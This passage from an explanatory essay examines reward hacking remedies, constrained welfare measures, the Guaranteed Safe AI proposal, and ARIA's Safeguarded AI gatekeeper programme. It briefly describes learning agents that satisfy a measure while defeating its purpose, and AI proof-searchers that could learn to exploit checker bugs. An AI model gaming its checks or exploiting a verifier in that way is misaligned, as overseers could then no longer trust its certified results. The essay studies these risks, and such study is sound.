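where a smaller λ keeps it closer to the baseline. The theorem shows that a good λ exists but not how to find it. In the budget example, the best place to stop is at 50 and 50, but an agency that knew this would already know the true welfare function. If spending had started at 60 and 40, even a small step would have done harm. Stopping early also gives up real gains when the proxy is good.

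Another remedy is to treat the stated goal as uncertain. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes methods that use the proxy as evidence of what the designer meant. The result depends heavily on how the system handles this uncertainty. Suppose the agency thinks true welfare is equally likely to be x alone or √(x × y). Maximising the average of the two allocates 85 to operations and 15 to home care. If people do need both, welfare is then 35, which is worse than at the start. Maximising the lower of the two allocates 50 to each, but if only operations mattered, the agency would have given up half the possible benefit. Neither method helps if nobody listed home care as something that might matter.

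Revising the proxy regularly requires less foresight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that in theory a person who keeps updating the proxy can gain from the system, even if the system behaves as badly as the proxy allows between updates. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that optimising a repaired proxy produces a policy no worse than the existing one.

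A public body can revise a proxy only if someone measures what it leaves out and has the power to act on it. OPTN corrected its points for blood type within months, while British liver patients have waited years for a change to the five-year limit. Each revision can also introduce new mistakes, and frequent changes make it harder for people to plan. Some harm, such as a death on a waiting list, happens before any review can help.

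### Welfare measures with legal constraints

Several proposals from 2026 would compute a measure of welfare and maximise it within legal limits. Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, gives the plainest version:

maximise w₁ × client benefit + w₂ × economic value + w₃ × benefit to society − w₄ × expected harm

subject to hard constraints: law, rights, safety, fiduciary duty and the institution's own policy. Sarker wants accountable officials to approve and review the weights, which is sensible, since neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Arrow's supplies them.

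But the constraints are only names. To run the program, someone would have to turn "rights" into a function that gives an answer for every case, and that work took years for the French quotas and family benefits. The framework also has no method for measuring benefit to society. Its simulations use invented decisions and test other parts of the proposal.

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) proposes a measure for a whole economy that multiplies scores for people's agency, their wellbeing and economic stability. It uses public statistics to derive limits on automation and minimum levels of redistribution and employment for each country, which regulators could then enforce.

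Kandasamy multiplies the three scores to ensure that all are adequate, but this works only weakly. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 multiply to 0.243, which is higher than the 0.216 from three scores of 0.6. A similar problem arose in the paper's own simulation, where learning agents found a state with high automation and little redistribution that satisfied the measure but defeated its purpose. Kandasamy concludes that a minimum level of redistribution needs separate enforcement. It would also be hard to say who had broken the rule if thousands of employers each automated a little and together pushed a country past its threshold.

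In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) uses probabilities instead of requiring certainty that a policy will comply with its constraints. The system simulates many possible futures for each policy and estimates how often the policy breaks a constraint and how bad the worst cases are. It then compares expected utility only among policies for which both estimates are below the institution's limits.

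This suits risks that nobody can eliminate, but it fits legal entitlements badly. If each simulated future stands for one claimant's case, a limit of 1 per cent would allow 1,000 unlawful decisions among 100,000 claimants. Benefit law does not usually state an acceptable rate of unlawful refusals, so the institution would have to choose one. Any of the 1,000 claimants could still win an appeal.

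## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Duffey's system estimates from simulations how often a policy will break its constraints. Guaranteed Safe AI would replace such estimates with proofs. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, designed it for AI systems that could endanger many lives. They would require developers to show that any system above some threshold of risk is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants must.

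### A model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts: a mathematical world model, a safety specification and a verifier. When the verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the model, it issues a certificate that other people can check.

Suppose a benefits agency wants an AI to schedule its payments, and requires that every approved claimant has the money within ten days. Banks take between one and three days to process a payment. The world model can allow any delay in that range without estimating how likely each one is. The verifier then has to prove that the AI sends every payment by day seven, because 7 + 3 = 10. A model that used the average delay of two days would allow payments to be sent on day eight, and some claimants would wait eleven days.

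Engineers call the wider range an over-approximation. It may include delays that never happen, but it must not leave out any that do.

The AI can remain a black box, since the verifier can check each schedule before the agency uses it. Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding it is very hard. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker may need only a few hundred lines of code, so people can inspect it even if they cannot follow the proof.

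### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The scales start at 0, which means that the part is missing. Some of the higher levels are:

| Part | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the requirement holds in every possible world |
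| Specification | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated tests that also examine the system's internal state | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at Level 8 or above. A Level 8 verifier measures how much a finite run of tests has left unchecked, and a Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

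The scales can also be applied to public systems. Parcoursup's quota proof has a Level 3 specification and needs no world model, because the quota concerns only the order of names on a list. DOGE's one-line prompt about humanities grants was a Level 2 specification, and CUTECat, which generates test households for French benefits, is close to a Level 5 verifier. A high level in one part does not make up for a fault in another. Even a Level 10 verifier would not have made Robodebt lawful, because its specification was unlawful.

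### The arithmetic of a relative guarantee

Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of serious harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and experts put the chance that the model is wrong at 1 per cent. If the model is wrong, the proof sets no limit, so the worst case is certain harm:

overall chance of harm ≤ 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01000099

The overall bound is about 1 per cent, or ten thousand times the proved figure. Lowering the proved figure to one in a billion would reduce the overall bound by only about one part in ten thousand, while halving the chance that the model is wrong would almost halve the bound.

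The bound is pessimistic, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm. If a wrong model led to harm one time in ten, the overall chance of harm would be about 0.1 per cent. A monitor can make harm less likely by comparing events with the model. In the payments example, it could detect the first transfer that takes four days and alert staff, who could pay people another way. But the proof supplies neither the 1 per cent nor the one in ten, so someone has to estimate both.

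The risk also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that may be wrong at each step with probability at most ε. A system that provably meets its specification within the model should then meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model of the banks has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong each day, the guarantee is 97 per cent for 30 days and 69 per cent for a year. Supporters of the proposal suggest certifying a system for a short period and switching it to a safe mode unless it passes again. This helps only if someone re-examines the model as well as the system, because twelve monthly certificates that rely on the same unexamined model give no more assurance than one yearly certificate.

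### Missing data, unpredictable people and physical machines

Critics of the proposal, several of whom work on formal verification or favour it for other uses, first object that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain design errors but did not cover the physics of landing or a faulty transistor. According to one analysis, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of that risk.

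This objection applies little to administrative tasks whose output is symbolic, such as a list of candidates in a lawful order, although the running code may still differ from the proved code, as it could at Parcoursup. It applies partly to the payments example, because the agency controls the date it sends the money but not the speed of the banks. It holds for society at large, because outcomes such as unemployment and public health depend on how people and nature behave.

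A second objection is that the data are missing. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, and in 2022 a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless by simulating a whole body is therefore far out of reach. Supporters reply that a sound model can leave many details unspecified. To show that a virus cannot infect people, they suggest checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and supporters admit that the full system they propose is beyond current capabilities.

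Robodebt shows how the reply works for a bounded task. In the earlier example, a person earned A$26,000 in half a year and received A$600 a fortnight for the other half. If the agency knows only the annual income and what it paid, the true debt could be anything from zero to A$7,800, the total benefit paid. It is zero if all the income came before the claim, and A$7,800 if the person earned at least A$1,150 in every fortnight on benefit. Averaging gave A$6,630. A sound model would have produced the full range, and because that range includes zero, the agency could not have proved that the person owed anything.

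The method can thus handle missing data in a bounded task, though sometimes only by giving no answer. For society at large, the predicted ranges may be too wide to be useful. If a model that accounts for its uncertainty predicts that a grant programme will leave unemployment between 5 and 12 per cent, nobody can certify that unemployment will stay below 8 per cent.

The proposal is hardest to apply where safety depends on the behaviour of people and institutions. Critics ask how anyone could model what a reader will do with a chatbot's answer, or specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. Supporters accept that the approach is poorly suited to chatbots and recommend it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

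This works for an administrative requirement that holds whatever people do. Parcoursup's quota proof, for example, covers any ranking a committee might submit. The approach does not work if the requirement depends on truthful inputs and people have a reason to adjust them, as Australian aged care assessors do. The objection succeeds against the larger ambition of modelling a whole society, because a model that lets people do anything would make almost nothing provable, and a model that restricts their behaviour may be wrong.

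Critics also ask how anyone can know that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Supporters propose tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic signatures that tie a certificate to a system. A public agency that controls its own servers could do much of this and let auditors check it, though claimants would have to trust the auditors. Applying these measures to every powerful AI system would require inspections of data centres around the world.

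Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about world models by pointing out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the models, but it does less to justify calling the resulting systems guaranteed, because explicit assumptions can still be false.

### Rice's theorem

A different objection comes from the theory of computation. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general method can decide whether a program has a given property, if the property concerns what the program computes and holds for some programs but not others. This seems to rule out a safety verifier.

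The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If someone had a perfect checker for the rule "never pays more than £500", they could take any program P and build a new one that first runs P and then pays £1,000. The new program breaks the rule exactly when P stops. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

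Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. If a program handles a finite list of claims, pays each once and ends each calculation with "pay the smaller of this amount and £500", the proof takes one line.

A verifier can also leave some programs undecided. Under the proposal, developers would design systems so that they can be proved safe, and the agency would not run a system without a proof. The verifier will sometimes reject a safe program, much as a Seldonian algorithm reports "no solution found" when the data are insufficient. The practical question is whether useful AI systems can pass.

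### Incomplete specifications of harm

Even a perfect verifier needs a definition of harm. Robin Young argues in *What Is Harm? Baby Don't Hurt Me!* (2025) that no specification can be complete if harm is defined by something outside it, such as human judgement. The argument uses a standard identity from information theory:

uncertainty about harm = what the specification resolves + what remains

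Suppose half of all cases are harmful, so there is one bit of uncertainty about whether any given case is harmful. If the specification settles three-quarters of the cases and is no better than a coin toss for the rest, it removes 0.75 bits on average and leaves 0.25. Young claims that the remaining uncertainty can never be zero.

The identity allows a remainder of zero. The impossibility comes from the added assumption that an outside standard of harm always contains something the specification does not capture. That assumption is plausible for harm in general, because people disagree about what counts as harm and new kinds appear, but it is false for some legal duties. If the law defines underpayment as paying less than the amount given by a published formula, a specification that uses the same formula leaves no uncertainty about whether an underpayment occurred.

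An incomplete specification can also be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative conditions, which are enough for safety but also rule out some harmless actions. For example, an agency could forbid its software from reducing any payment without an official's approval. This would stop the software from making harmful reductions on its own, even if nobody had defined which reductions are harmful, but it would not stop harmful delays. Such gaps matter more when a system searches hard for ways to raise its score. Marklund and colleagues derived their information bound for this same situation.

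### What Britain has funded

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million behind a programme based on these ideas. Its first director was David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original plan, in which advanced AI would help to build a "gatekeeper" that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits. Possible uses included balancing electricity grids and improving clinical trials. The programme has changed a great deal since then:

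| Part | Original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | languages and software for models, specifications and certificates | continuing, with a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop the AI capabilities | cancelled, and the money moved to tools |
| Applications | gatekeepers for grids, trials and telecommunications | redirected to cybersecurity |

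The tools part is the broadest. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded projects lists 22 theory teams, which are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages for writing models and specifications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* reports expected funding of £14.2 million for software infrastructure and ways for people to review the models. Six more teams study how specifications can reflect social values and proper governance, according to an earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

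ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so the capabilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. He thought he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that the applications part had begun with nine teams. ARIA let them finish but cancelled the next round for physical systems. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, took over as director, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

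The programme's goal has changed too. The original aim was to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers might target. This is a sensible retreat to an area where formal proofs already work, but it leaves the control of advanced AI mostly to others.

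ARIA's current programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The most concrete result it reports comes from a team that interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. The team is still working with companies on applications, so it has made progress on world models but does not yet have a certified system in use. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

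### Bugs in verified software

Ordinary software shows what proofs can achieve when the specification is fairly clear. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes an American military research programme that built verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, between 2012 and 2017. Expert attackers could not break the software. But verification took a lot of labour. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year.

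Formally verified systems can still have bugs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems. Some could crash servers or give users wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions behind the proofs, mostly where verified code interacted with unverified code.

In a 2026 case that followed the same pattern, a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the language of the proof assistant Lean. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) reports that testers then ran the program 105 million times with Claude's help and found two bugs, both outside the verified code.

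One bug was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains. The other could let an attacker make the program unavailable. The tester attributes the second bug to a missing specification, in a passage quoted in bumbledraven's discussion thread (2026). The main theorem concerns files that the program itself has compressed, but attackers can send it any file.

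Mistakes in the proof checker are possible but much rarer than wrong or missing requirements, according to the newsletter Computer Things.

### When AI writes the proofs

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, on which general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. In 2026 Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s. Claude's version is too long for anyone to check by reading. It has 13 million lines, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

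Trail of Bits also found a bug that made Lean accept a tiny, bogus proof of the same theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Anyone can rerun a genuine proof on a repaired checker, so the damage from such a bug need not last. But such bugs matter more when AI systems search for proofs on a huge scale, because a system rewarded for passing the checker could learn to exploit them. Ammann suggests verifying proof checkers themselves.

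Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable case because its specification fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what every word means. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Public rules tend to be longer and more open to interpretation. For France's housing benefits, much of the work is deciding what the legal text requires.

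Suppose an agency spends ten months validating a specification and ten months proving that its software meets it. If AI cuts the time needed for the proof by 99 per cent, the total falls from 20 months to 10.1. Any further improvement in proof-writing would save at most three days.

AI can also speed up validation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications differ. Vernie and Grabmair did this with EU law. But finding such a case does not resolve it. For example, French tenants who share a rented bedroom still had no official answer after researchers reported the conflict in the rules.
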